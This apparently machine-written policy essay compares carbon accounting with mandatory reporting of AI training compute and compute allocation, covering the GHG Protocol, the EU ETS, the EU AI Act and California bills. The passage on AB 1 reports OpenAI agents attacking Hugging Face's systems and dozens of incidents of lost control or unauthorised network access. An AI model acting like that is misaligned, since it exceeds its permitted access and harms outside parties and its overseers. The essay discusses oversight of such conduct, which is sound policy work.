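# Carbon accounting as a model for mandatory reporting of AI training compute and capabilities

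## What carbon accounting and AI compute reporting measure

Carbon accounting is the practice of estimating and reporting how much greenhouse gas a company, site, product or country emits. Companies have had a common standard for it since 2001, and many governments now base mandatory reporting on that standard. Since 2023, governments have also required, or proposed to require, companies training the largest artificial intelligence (AI) models to report how much computing power they use, how they divide it among kinds of work, and what the resulting models can do. In both cases, private firms report something outsiders cannot easily see, and largely calculate it themselves. People designing rules for AI can learn from carbon accounting's longer record to the extent that the two tasks are alike.

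### Emissions inventories and the three scopes

The basic document of carbon accounting is the emissions inventory, a list of an organisation's or site's greenhouse gas emissions over a period, usually a year. Carbon dioxide is the largest entry for most firms. Accountants convert methane, nitrous oxide and the other gases into the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause the same warming, so that all the gases can be added into one total in tonnes. Firms mostly calculate these figures from records of the fuel they burn and the electricity and goods they buy, and only sometimes measure the gases directly.

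Most company inventories follow the rules of the Greenhouse Gas Protocol, or GHG Protocol, a partnership that the World Resources Institute (a research organisation) and the World Business Council for Sustainable Development (a business association) convened in 1998. It published its *Corporate Standard* in 2001 and revised it in 2004. The standard has since spread widely, according to the official history in GHG Protocol's *Corporate Accounting and Reporting Standard (Corporate Standard), Version 3.0 Standard Development Plan* (2026). Over 22,000 companies disclosed environmental information through CDP, a non-profit reporting platform, in 2025, up from fewer than 5,000 in 2014. More than 40 jurisdictions are adopting or have proposed plans to adopt an international disclosure rule that relies on the standard. The next full version of the standard is due in late 2028.

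The standard sorts emissions into three scopes. *Investigating compatibility between physical greenhouse gas emissions accounting and general-purpose financial statements* (Jia, 2025), an Oxford doctoral thesis, illustrates them with Ford Motor Company. Scope 1 covers direct emissions from fuel burned in plants and vehicles that Ford owns or controls. Scope 2 covers emissions from generating the electricity, steam, heating and cooling that Ford buys. Scope 3 covers all other emissions up and down the supply chain, from making Ford's steel to burning petrol in the cars it sells. The *Corporate Standard* requires companies to report scopes 1 and 2 but lets them choose what to report from scope 3. A separate 2011 standard, GHG Protocol's *Corporate Value Chain (Scope 3) Accounting and Reporting Standard*, sets rules for companies that want to report all three.

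The division into scopes was a compromise. According to Jia, some of the standard's drafters wanted a company to be responsible only for emissions it owned and controlled. Others pointed to firms like BP, whose fuel produces most of its emissions when customers burn it. Separating the scopes gave both groups the figures they wanted.

### Company reports and site monitoring

Emissions trading is based on emissions from individual sites. A government limits the total that a group of power stations and factories may emit and issues allowances up to that limit. Operators with more allowances than they need can sell the surplus. In the European Union's Emissions Trading System (EU ETS), one allowance covers one tonne of carbon dioxide.

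The European Commission's *Explore the basics of the EU ETS* describes the system's yearly cycle. Before the year begins, the operator of a site must get a public authority to approve its monitoring plan, which forms part of its emissions permit. The operator then monitors its emissions through the calendar year, has an accredited verifier check the annual report, and submits it by 31 March. By 30 September it must surrender allowances to match its emissions. An operator that falls short is publicly named and pays €100 for each missing tonne, adjusted for inflation.

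The aim, in the words of a guide for operators from the European Commission (2022), is that "a tonne emitted is a tonne reported". Ireland's EPA, in *ETS Monitoring, reporting and verification*, gives the reason: if member states measured a tonne differently, an allowance would be worth more in one country than in another. (The EPA is the country's environmental regulator.)

The two systems also count different things. A car plant in the EU ETS would report the gas from its own boilers and ovens. It would not report emissions from the cars it sells or from the power station that supplies it, which files its own report. *Towards Harmonized Carbon Accounting* (Jeong, Hezir and colleagues, 2026), written for the EFI Foundation, an American energy research group, compared four national and regional schemes and found that none of their methods supports both site-level and company-level reporting.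 A regulator therefore cannot simply work out a company's total from its sites' reports, or the sites' figures from the company's total.

### What AI developers count

An AI model is a very large set of numbers called parameters. Training adjusts these numbers by repeatedly passing data through the model, which takes a great deal of arithmetic. Each arithmetic step is usually a floating-point operation, or FLOP. Training compute is the total number of operations used to train a model, and it depends on which operations are counted.

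This total is easy to confuse with the speed of a chip, which engineers give in FLOP per second. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, illustrate the difference with Nvidia's A100, which is rated at 312 trillion operations per second. An A100 running at that speed for a week performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations.

The same week amounts to 168 GPU-hours. A GPU-hour is one AI chip in use for one hour, a more practical unit for anyone who rents or schedules chips. At the A100's rated speed, a training run of 10^26 operations (the reporting threshold in a 2023 US executive order) would take about 89 million GPU-hours. Real runs fall short of the rated speed, so converting GPU-hours into FLOP requires an assumption about what fraction of that speed the chips reached. Newer chips also perform more operations per hour than older ones, so analysts often convert a mixed stock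 of chips into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same computing power.

Compute allocation is the division of a developer's computing power among research, training, safety work and serving customers. In Gan's (2026) model, in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, every unit of compute goes to exactly one of three uses: serving customers, research that makes AI models more capable, or research that makes them less likely to cause harm. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) distinguishes several stages of training, as well as evaluation, experiments, AI agents at work inside the company, and service to outside users. It rates the data as fairly easy to get, because developers already track compute closely to control costs, and names sorting the compute into categories as the main difficulty. Gan adds that safety research is hard to tell from capability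 research, and that genuine safety work can also make models more capable.

A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, especially whether it can perform tasks that could cause serious harm, such as breaking into computer systems without human help. The results are scores on particular tests, which cannot be added up across a company the way tonnes or FLOP can. If a developer changes the test, the unit of measurement changes too.

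### Why regulators took an interest in training compute

Regulators want to find models that may be dangerous before they reach the public, but most facts about a model become available too late or are too hard to establish. Heim and Koessler argue that training compute is an exception. A developer can calculate it easily, estimate it before training starts, and settle the figure before release. A company that rents out chips can confirm how much compute a customer used without learning how the model works. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025) lists expected compute, in FLOP, among what a company could share before a large run begins, along with the planned dates and the capability it expects.

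Training compute has also tracked capability. Researchers found that models trained with more compute make smaller errors in predicting text or other data, a relationship described by scaling laws. Models with smaller errors have tended to be more capable. Few companies can afford the largest training runs, and the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) counts this in favour of verification because inspectors would have few places to look. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) argues that governments could use compute to see what developers are doing, steer resources towards beneficial uses and enforce prohibitions.

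Heim and Koessler call training compute an imperfect proxy for risk and would use it only as a first filter, with capability evaluations helping to decide what a developer must then do. An accurate count of carbon dioxide emissions measures harm directly, because each tonne causes the same warming wherever it is emitted. Arithmetic operations are not harmful in themselves, so even a perfectly accurate compute report could mislead a regulator about danger.

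### The parts of a reporting system

Carbon accounting and AI compute reporting each need a boundary that defines which entities and activities a report must include, a method for estimating a figure from records, and an outside check on the boundary and the method.

Corporate carbon reporting is loose on boundaries, methods and verification. Under the GHG Protocol, a company can draw its boundary by ownership share, financial control or operational control, and it has a choice of data and methods. Jeong and colleagues note that it can also verify its own figures. In the EU ETS, by contrast, the rules fix the site's boundary, an authority approves the method in advance, and an accredited verifier checks the result.

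CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, pointed out that compute, unlike money and carbon, had no accounting standards. In 2024 Heim and Koessler still found no standard method for measuring training compute, and no agreement on whether to count the extra training that follows a model's main run. On outside checks, the AI developer Anthropic announced in September 2026, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, that it plans to give evaluators from several independent organisations access to its internal data.

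Strength in one part of a reporting system does not make up for weakness in another. For example, checking that a company added its figures correctly does not correct for activities left outside the reporting boundary.

### Four uses, and what each demands

How strict reporting rules must be depends on who the report is for. Investors compare companies, so they need every company to use the same method. Members of the public, including researchers and campaigners, can learn a good deal from rough figures, provided the figures are complete and the method stays the same from year to year.

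A reported figure can also determine which duties apply. Under the EU ETS, aircraft operators that emit less than 25,000 tonnes a year may use a simplified tool and skip further verification. Under the EU's AI Act, training compute above 10^25 FLOP subjects a model to additional obligations. A figure used this way has to be available early, but it has to be accurate only near the threshold.

Enforcing a cap requires the most rigorous reporting. Each unit carries a price or a penalty, so every unit must be defined the same way and appear in exactly one report. Enforcing minimum shares would require equal rigor. Gan describes a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, that developers devote at least a set share of compute to customers and another to safety research. An inspector could not enforce these minimums without knowing precisely what belongs in each category.

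A standard built for one of these uses can fail at another even when everybody follows it. In Jia's example, four companies form a supply chain, each emits 10 tonnes, and none buys electricity. Each reports 10 tonnes of its own and 30 tonnes of scope 3 emissions from the other three. Every report correctly gives 40 tonnes for the chain, but adding the four together gives 160. The overlap helps managers find places to cut emissions, because each firm can see the whole chain. But the reports would not work for a cap on total emissions, because each tonne would be counted four times.

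World Resources Institute's *E-Ledgers vs. GHG Protocol Approaches to Emissions Reporting* defends the overlap on this ground, arguing that whether double counting matters depends on how people use the information. The institute helped to create the standard it is defending, and the EFI Foundation, which criticises the overlap, promotes its own rival ledger system. Both agree, however, that the purpose of a carbon account shapes its design. Governments have acted as if they agreed too. When the EU put a carbon price on imports, it wrote new methods for that purpose instead of using the existing product standards.

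The GHG Protocol warns that its scope 3 standard is "not designed to support comparisons between companies", but Jia found that investors used corporate emissions data to compare and rate companies and to build index funds.

Compute figures are open to the same misuse. A cloud provider and the developer that rents its chips might both report the same GPU-hours, which is fine in a register of who has access to computing power but would cause double counting in a national total. The precision needed also depends on how a figure is used. Heim and Koessler consider the exact method of counting training compute uncritical, because the compute behind the largest runs has grown about fourfold a year and a modest error soon stops mattering. That reasoning is fair for a threshold that triggers regulation, but it doesn't help someone judging a developer by the share of its compute spent on safety.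 Anthropic put its share at about 6 percent of its research and development compute for one week in July 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). Relabelling an equal amount of other research as safety work would double that figure.

### How far the analogy reaches

Carbon accounting can help predict how compute reporting will work, but the comparison alone proves nothing about AI. A resemblance between two reporting forms is weak evidence that they will fail in the same way. A finding from carbon reporting applies to compute reporting only if its cause is also present there, and this has to be checked separately for each finding.

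Jia cites a study of South Korean power plants in which burning anthracite coal gave off 10.8 percent more carbon dioxide than the international default figure implied. The finding has no bearing on chips if the cause is the chemistry of the fuel. But a similar gap may well appear in compute reports if the cause is that operators apply an average to equipment that differs from it, because a developer who converts GPU-hours into FLOP with an assumed rate of use is doing much the same thing.

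## Reporting duties in force, withdrawn and proposed

Governments have written emissions reporting rules for more than twenty years and are now cutting back several of the largest. Rules for AI developers are about three years old and mostly expanding. The legal texts show which requirements legislatures adopt, which they remove before a vote, and which survive a change of government.

### Carbon rules

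The EU Emissions Trading System has required yearly reports since 2005 and remains in force. It covers combustion plants with more than 20 megawatts of heat input, along with listed industries such as steel and cement.

The United States has no national carbon market, but large sites have reported their emissions to the US Environmental Protection Agency (US EPA) since 2010. Congress asked for this Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program in a spending law at the end of 2007. About 8,000 sites and fuel suppliers file reports, most of them because they emit at least 25,000 tonnes a year. The agency checks the figures without outside auditors, using automated tests and follow-up questions, and publishes them site by site.

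In September 2025 the US EPA proposed to end reporting for 46 of the program's 47 source categories and to suspend it until 2034 for the remaining one, oil and gas systems. The agency argued that the law required it to collect data only for a methane charge, which Congress had created in 2022 and had just postponed to 2034. It estimated that the change would save businesses up to $2.4 billion.

The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted a climate disclosure rule in March 2024. The 2022 draft would have required many listed companies to report scope 3 emissions. The final rule dropped scope 3 and required scopes 1 and 2 only from larger companies, and only where the figures were material to investors. States and business groups sued at once. The SEC suspended the rule a month after adopting it, and no company has had to file under it. In March 2025, under new leadership, the SEC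 voted to stop defending the rule in court.

The EU's Corporate Sustainability Reporting Directive, which covers emissions among many other subjects, got further. As adopted in 2022, it would have applied to about 50,000 companies. The first of them published reports in 2025, and that same year the European Commission proposed exempting about 80 percent of the companies covered. The version the EU adopted in February 2026 covers only companies with more than 1,000 employees and more than €450 million in turnover. It kept the requirement for limited assurance, a lighter check by an independent auditor, and dropped a planned move to a more thorough one.

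California passed two climate disclosure laws in 2023. SB 253 applies to companies that do business in the state and have more than $1 billion in revenue. They must report scope 1 and 2 emissions from 2026 and scope 3 emissions from 2027, follow the GHG Protocol, and hire an independent assurance provider. SB 261 applies to companies with more than $500 million in revenue and requires them to report their climate-related financial risks every two years.

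The US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, sued over both laws. In November 2025 a federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, blocked SB 261 while it considered the case but declined to block SB 253. The state's air regulator then set 10 August 2026 as the deadline for the first SB 253 reports and waived the outside check for those reports. It told companies it would not enforce SB 261 while the court's order stood.

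### AI rules before December 2026

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, created the first American duty to report on AI training. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from industry. For any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, companies had to tell the Commerce Department about their training activities, their protections against theft of the model, and its results in safety tests. Owners of very large computing clusters had to report each cluster's location and total computing power, but the order did not expressly ask for the total operations in each training run. It gave the public no access to either figure. In September 2024 the department proposed making the reports quarterly. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, before that rule was final.

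The EU's AI Act gives developers two weeks to notify the European Commission once they know that a general-purpose model has passed or will pass 10^25 FLOP of training compute, and they must supply the information that shows this. They must also keep technical documentation that includes the compute used in training, and give it to the Commission's AI Office on request. The public does not see the compute figure, but the Commission must publish a list of the models it classes as posing systemic risk. These duties began in August 2025, and the Commission's power to fine developers followed a year later.

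Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, California's first attempt at a frontier AI law, in 2024 and convened a working group, which reported in June 2025. A committee analysis for the California Assembly describes the successor bill, SB 53, as much narrower, with "a very light-touch approach" that relies on transparency. Winshell (2025) reports in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* that lawmakers weakened SB 53 after lobbying by the technology industry, conceding safety and liability provisions. The final law omits an earlier draft's requirement for yearly independent audits from 2030.

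California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It covers frontier developers, defined as those that train a model with more than 10^26 operations, and places heavier duties on those with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. These large developers must publish a safety framework and, with each new model, a report that summarises their risk assessments. They must also send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (CalOES) regular summaries of the risks from using models internally. All frontier developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days. The law uses training compute only to decide who is covered, and does not require anyone to report a compute figure to the state or the public.

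The choice of who to cover was deliberate and provisional. *California SB 53 September 2025* (California Legislature, 2025) acknowledges in its findings that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risk in future and that further legislation may then be needed. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), written with a group convened by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains more broadly that lawmakers may entrench bad rules if they act early or leave people exposed if they wait. SB 53 is meant to produce evidence in the meantime by trusting companies to design and disclose their own safety practices, while giving public bodies some power to check.

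New York and Illinois followed. American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares the three state laws and finds that all share a core of transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027 and requires developers to report critical incidents within 72 hours. An earlier version, described in the New York State Senate's *Sen. Gounardes' AI Safety Bill Passes the State Senate*, applied to companies that had spent over $100 million on computing for training. The final law instead uses a threshold of more than $500 million in revenue, which appears in ordinary financial accounts. Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027 and, from 2028, requires the independent yearly audit that California removed. Neither law makes reporting training compute or its allocation a main duty, so neither gives the public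 those figures.

At the federal level, a June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) argues that it has worked like one. Also in June, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw two models for several weeks. The administration has refused to release information about the framework, so outsiders cannot tell whether developers report compute figures under it.

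By autumn 2026, only the EU had a duty in force to report a model's training compute, and no government required developers to publish how they divided their computing power. In October 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed filling the second gap with verified compute allocation disclosure, in which developers regularly report their compute allocation and a third-party auditor checks the report.

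### SB 27 and monthly compute reports

State Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, on 7 December 2026. Its sponsors are California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, and two advocacy groups, Encode AI and the Secure AI Project. According to Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act*, the bill would require large frontier developers to publish each month how they split their computing resources between risk mitigation, research and development, and serving customers, subject to independent verification. The summary does not mention a separate figure for the total operations used to train each model.

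The reports would support limits on what developers do. According to Focal News' *California Bill Would Cap Computing Power for Self-Improving AI* (2026), the bill would cap the share of computing power companies can devote to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable successors. It would also make companies wait before using a new model internally to train others. CalOES would review both limits every quarter. Data Governance Signal adds that the office could require a minimum share of compute for risk mitigation. Before taking any such step, it would have to make regulatory findings and consider less burdensome options.

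*RTFB*, a blogger's reading of both California bills (Mowshowitz, 2026), describes SB 27 as much more aggressive than the other. It says the bill's limits on research compute are proportional, but that the bill also allows for limits on the speed of progress and potentially for absolute limits on how capable models may become. Mowshowitz endorses SB 27, but admits that a year earlier the risk of poor or overly strict implementation would have ruled out an endorsement.

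Becker argues for a cap on the grounds that self-improvement could make AI capabilities grow faster than humans can control. Focal News' *California Lawmakers Open Session with Sweeping AI Safety Bills* (2026) quotes the senator as telling reporters, "We have to be able to cap that, to throttle it back." Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher who spoke alongside Becker, said that companies neglect basic safety practices because none of them will risk falling behind competitors, according to White's *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*.

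Becker said that the bill would apply to the five labs moving fastest, without naming them, and that the cost of independent evaluation was undecided. The bill would also need a way to measure which labs are moving fastest, and a developer just outside the five would face no cap.

The categories matter more, because a monthly report with one line for research and development would not show whether a company had kept within a cap on self-improvement. That line would also include other work, so inspectors would need either a finer breakdown or a cap on the whole line. A minimum for risk mitigation would also give developers a reason to relabel other research as safety work.

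A limit on shares also works differently from a limit on amounts. Under a 30 percent cap, a developer with a million H100-equivalents may use 300,000 for the capped work, and one with 200,000 may use 60,000. If the larger developer adds 100,000 for its customers, its research allowance rises by 30,000. Under a cap on total emissions, a site cannot gain permission to emit by growing another part of its business. According to Mowshowitz's summary, Roon, a pseudonymous AI commentator, likes AB 1 but has mixed feelings about SB 27 because its measures include fractional compute caps.

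### AB 1 and embedded evaluators

AB 1, introduced the same day, would rewrite SB 53. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026) justifies the change on the grounds that it was unclear in SB 53's first year whether any known incident met the reporting threshold. In one of those incidents, OpenAI's AI agents attacked the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Much of what the public knows about such incidents came from companies' voluntary disclosures. OpenAI later acknowledged 79 other incidents that involved lost control of models or access to outside networks, Focal News reports, and Bonta sued the company in November.

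The bill would widen the definition of a critical incident to cover these cases and shorten the deadline from 15 days to 24 hours. If lives are at imminent risk, the developer would have one hour. Developers would also have to assess their models for catastrophic risk before internal use as well as before release. CalOES could issue emergency orders to contain an incident or to disclose information about it.

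The state would assign outside examiners, called embedded evaluators, to large developers. Illinois requires an audit in which an examiner looks back over a year, but an embedded evaluator could follow decisions closer to when staff make them. State assignment also matters because a company that can choose its own examiner can look for a lenient one. News From The States' *'Evaluators' are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (2026) reports that California and dozens of countries want mandatory AI audits while lawmakers are still learning what the job involves.

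AB 1 changes who is covered in two ways. Mowshowitz reports that it lowers the threshold for a frontier model to 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the figure in SB 53 and the same as the EU's. For the strictest duties, it replaces the test of $500 million in revenue with one of more than $100 million a year spent on frontier research and development. A company with large research costs and few customers would meet the new test but not the present one. However, officials would have to decide what counts as frontier research spending, whereas revenue already has an accounting definition.

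Bauer-Kahan's summary does not list a compute figure among what developers must report under AB 1. Compute would still determine which developers are covered, with a lower threshold. Of the two bills, therefore, only SB 27 would make compute figures public.

Both bills carry out recommendations from a review that the Newsom administration published in November 2026, and in places go further. Mowshowitz quotes staff at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, two of the companies the bills would regulate, who welcome one or both. The legislative session starts in earnest on 4 January 2027. Newsom and the governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, have expressed support for new AI measures, but judging by SB 1047 and SB 53, either bill could lose its stricter provisions before a vote.

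The table compares the main rules with set terms and the two new bills.

| Rule | Threshold | What is reported | To whom | How often | Who checks | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Emissions Trading System | 20 megawatts of heat input, or a listed industry | Tonnes emitted by each site | Public authority | Yearly | Accredited verifier | €100 per missing tonne, adjusted for inflation |
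| US Greenhouse Gas Reporting Program (US EPA has proposed ending most of it) | 25,000 tonnes a year for most sites | Tonnes emitted by each site | US EPA, which publishes them | Yearly | US EPA | Daily fines under the Clean Air Act |
| California SB 253 | $1 billion revenue | Scopes 1 and 2; scope 3 from 2027 | State and public | Yearly | Independent assurance provider | Up to $500,000 a year |
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP for presumed systemic risk | Notification and documentation, including training compute | European Commission | Within two weeks of the threshold; documentation on request | AI Office | Up to 3% of world turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
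| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations; heavier duties above $500 million revenue | Frameworks, model reports, incidents; no compute figure | Public and CalOES | With each model; incidents in 15 days | No independent audit | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | $500 million revenue for large developers | Frameworks and incidents | Public and state | Incidents in 72 hours | State office | Up to $1 million for a first violation |
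| California SB 27 (bill) | Large frontier developers | Compute allocation | Public | Monthly | Independent evaluators | Set in section 6 |
| California AB 1 (bill) | 10^25 FLOP; strictest duties above $100 million yearly research spending | Risk assessments and incidents | State and public | Incidents in 24 hours, or one hour if lives are at risk | State-assigned evaluators | Set in section 11 |

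### Compelled speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution limits the government's power to compel speech, and companies argue that a duty to publish a report is compelled speech. In *Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel* (1985), the Supreme Court allowed governments to require businesses to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about their services, if the requirement is reasonably related to a public interest and not too burdensome. Courts review other compelled statements more strictly.

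The Chamber of Commerce argues that California's climate laws force companies to take part in a political debate and to publish estimates they do not trust. The state replies that emissions are facts, and that investors and customers need them to judge companies' climate claims. In November 2025, the Ninth Circuit blocked the law that requires companies to report climate risks but not the one that requires them to report emissions in tonnes. The order is consistent with a distinction between numbers and opinions, but the judges gave no reasons, so it is weak support for a general rule.

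Courts have also explained their objections to some reporting requirements. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit considered a California law that required online businesses to write reports on how their products might harm children. It found that the requirement probably violated the First Amendment, even though the reports were confidential, because it made companies give opinions on a contested subject. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), the same court objected to a law that made social media companies explain how they defined categories such as hate speech. In a 2015 case about minerals from war zones, a federal appeals court in Washington struck down a requirement that companies describe their products as not "found to be DRC conflict free", but left other parts of the reporting rule in place.

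A total of operations or GPU-hours is similar to a tonnage of emissions and should be the easiest AI figure to defend in court. Compute allocation is harder to defend, because a developer that must sort its work into "risk mitigation" and "research and development" must also judge publicly what its research is for. A state could reduce this difficulty by defining the categories by observable features, such as which team ran a job. The catastrophic-risk assessments in SB 53 and AB 1 look most like the reports in *NetChoice*. Their defenders can answer that a test result is a fact and that the duty concerns severe physical danger, not lawful expression. However, the court in *NetChoice* was sceptical of one kind of mandatory risk report.

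### Trade secrets

Manufacturers told the US EPA that rivals could work out their production methods from the data behind an emissions figure. Under the Clean Air Act, emission data cannot be confidential, so the tonnes emitted are public. To protect some sensitive inputs, such as how much raw material a plant used, the agency has operators enter them into a government tool that recalculates the emissions and flags errors. The agency keeps the result of the check but not the inputs.

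AI laws have mostly protected confidential information by letting companies withhold it. California's SB 53 lets developers remove trade secrets, and details that would endanger security, from what they publish. The law also includes findings to justify limiting public access to government records, as the state constitution requires. Under the EU's AI Act, officials who receive documentation must protect confidential business information. But in December 2025 the developer xAI sued over a separate California law on disclosing training data, arguing that the state was taking its trade secrets and compelling speech.

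A sharp rise in monthly research compute could show competitors that a large training run had begun, and several months of figures might help them guess when a model would appear. A yearly emissions total usually does not reveal this kind of information. A state can reduce the risk by publishing percentages instead of amounts, rounding them, or delaying publication while giving the regulator the full figures at once. Anthropic's decision to publish its safety share for one week also makes it difficult to argue that every such percentage is a secret, though one week's figure reveals little about the timing of future models. If the report is meant to enforce a cap, delaying publication hinders public scrutiny but not the regulator.

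### Cost and the charge of regulatory capture

The US EPA cited cost as its argument for ending most of its program, and the European Commission did the same for narrowing its directive. The objection has some force in carbon reporting because the rules covered thousands of companies, and scope 3 requires each of them to get data from its suppliers. Five AI developers, or even twenty, could report their compute without a comparable search. They already track it, so the new costs would be sorting it into legal categories and paying evaluators. Becker's office has not yet said who would pay the evaluators. These costs would probably be modest relative to the spending of companies above AB 1's $100 million threshold. Delaying a model could cost much more than the paperwork, but that delay would come from SB 27's caps and waiting periods, and a reporting duty without those limits would avoid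 it.

The cost argument leads to the charge of regulatory capture, that large companies welcome rules because smaller rivals cannot afford to comply. Carbon reporting rules address this by exempting smaller companies, and the EU's latest cut to its rules raised a size threshold again. Mowshowitz similarly argues that the California bills would put OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at a disadvantage to everyone else, because the bills' meaningful restrictions apply only to frontier developers.

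That reply works for SB 53 and most of AB 1. It is weaker for thresholds set at a fixed number of operations, because computing power becomes cheaper and a threshold that covers a handful of companies today will cover smaller ones later. AB 1's spending test limits this problem for the strictest duties but not for the basic ones. SB 27 would restrain the leading companies but could also preserve their ranking. If the sponsors do cap research as a share of compute, the company with the most chips keeps the most compute for research, and a smaller rival within the five could not catch up by concentrating its resources on research.

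### What made some carbon mandates last

The rules abandoned fastest relied on executive power. One president created the 2023 AI reporting duty by executive order, and another revoked it within fifteen months. The SEC wrote its climate rule under its general powers to protect investors, without an instruction from Congress on climate, and a change in the commission's membership was enough to end its defence of the rule. California's SB 253 and the EU's emissions trading system are legislation, which takes more votes to undo.

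Legislation alone was not enough to keep reporting duties in place. The EU cut back its sustainability directive through the ordinary legislative process before most companies in its scope had filed a first report and before many readers relied on the reports. The American reporting program had about fifteen years of data and many users when the US EPA moved to cut it.

Instead of ending oil and gas reporting permanently, the agency proposed to resume it when the methane charge returns, because the charge needs the figures. Companies that store carbon dioxide underground also used the program's reports to support claims for a federal tax credit. More depends on reporting in the EU's trading system than under any other carbon rule. Companies trade allowances based on the reports, governments earn revenue by auctioning new allowances, and operators who pay for every tonne have reason to want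 their competitors' emissions measured properly. These cases at most suggest that reporting duties are more likely to survive when other policies or companies depend on the reports, since the cases are few and the surviving duties also differ from the others in age, country and politics.

The carbon example favours AI rules that attach some consequence to the reported number. SB 53's reports have few official uses beyond informing the state and the public. SB 27 would use reported compute allocation every quarter to adjust and enforce its limits, which would make the reports harder to abolish on their own. But its caps would create no valuable allowances or public revenue, so companies would have less to lose from repeal than holders of carbon allowances do.

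Developers might still want to know that their rivals were complying. The legislators behind the California, New York and Illinois laws appealed to that interest in the California Senate's *Bores, Didech and Wiener propose independently verified agreement*, which calls on leading companies to agree to pace the development of more powerful models until safety research catches up. A developer that slows down under such an agreement needs evidence that the others are counting honestly, just as an operator that pays for its emissions does.

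In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws, and asked federal regulators to consider a national disclosure standard that would override them. California's SB 53 similarly overrides any local rule adopted from 2025 onwards on how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. A federal standard could make compute reports uniform nationwide, or replace them with something as private as the June 2026 framework.

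## Where the boundary of a report is drawn

Two companies can keep accurate records and still publish figures that aren't comparable, because their reporting boundaries differ. In carbon accounting, a company first decides which plants, offices and subsidiaries belong to it, and then which of their direct and indirect emissions to report. AI rules must similarly specify which firm is responsible for reporting a model and how much of the computing used to develop it counts.

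### One power station counted three ways

The GHG Protocol's *Corporate Standard* offers three approaches to reporting emissions from operations with shared ownership. Under the equity-share approach, a company reports a share of an operation's emissions equal to its economic stake. Under financial control, it reports all emissions from any operation whose financial and operating policies it can direct for its own benefit, and none from the rest. Under operational control, it reports all emissions from the operations it has full authority to run, whoever owns them.

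Suppose two companies own a power station that emits a million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year. Northfield owns 60 percent of it and controls its finances. Southport owns 40 percent and runs the plant.

| Approach | Northfield reports | Southport reports |
|---|---|---|
| Equity share | 600,000 tonnes | 400,000 tonnes |
| Financial control | 1,000,000 tonnes | 0 |
| Operational control | 0 | 1,000,000 tonnes |

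The two figures add up to the true total as long as both partners use the same approach. The standard requires a company to apply one approach to all its operations, but it does not require partners to choose the same one. If Northfield chooses financial control and Southport chooses operational control, each reports the full million tonnes, and if they choose the other way round, neither reports any.

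A company that leaves a venture out of scopes 1 and 2 can still report its share of the venture's emissions as an investment under scope 3, but scope 3 is optional. Northfield could therefore own most of a power station and, within the rules, report no direct emissions from it.

The approaches suit different readers. Northfield's shareholders care most about the equity share because they would bear 60 percent of any carbon price. A regulator that wants cleaner equipment has to deal with whoever runs the plant, so the EU ETS puts the duty to report on a site's operator.

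AI developers also build models together. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), one body, which the AI Act calls the provider, is normally responsible for the whole model. A firm that commissions a model and sells it under its own name is the provider even if another firm trained it. In a consortium, the provider is usually the coordinator and sometimes the consortium itself. The guidelines do not divide a model's compute by ownership, so if two firms each contribute 6 × 10^24 FLOP to one model, its total is 1.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is above the 10^25 threshold.

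### The same tonne in several reports

Scopes 1 and 2 are meant to keep two companies from reporting the same emissions in the same scope, which works if the companies draw their boundaries the same way. Two companies can still report the same emissions in Scope 3, because every tonne in it is someone else's direct emission.

Five companies can report the same tonne of carbon dioxide while all following the rules. When a lorry carries furniture to a shop, the haulage company reports the lorry's emissions under scope 1. The furniture maker that hired the lorry and the shop that bought the furniture can both report them under scope 3 as transport. The refiner that sold the diesel and the manufacturer that sold the lorry can each report them as emissions from the use of their products. An analyst could not subtract the overlap using the totals alone, because they do not show how much of one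 company's scope 3 is already in another's.

### Emissions that inventories leave out

Omissions are harder to detect than overlaps because there is no second report to compare. *Emissions Omissions* (Yona, 2025), a law review article that draws on 54 interviews, argues that governments and companies often leave out emissions they could measure and reduce.

Yona's leading example is California's wildfires. The state's air regulator excluded them from the inventory that California uses to track progress towards its climate targets. Averaged over two decades, the fires emitted about as much each year as all the state's diesel vehicles. Human activity and infrastructure start most of the fires. Investigators blamed one 2021 fire on a utility that had poorly managed the vegetation near its power lines and responded late to damage.

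Yona reports that scientific estimates of global emissions are at least 30 percent higher than the amount national governments account for. Boundaries may not explain the whole gap, because a government can also include a source but underestimate its emissions.

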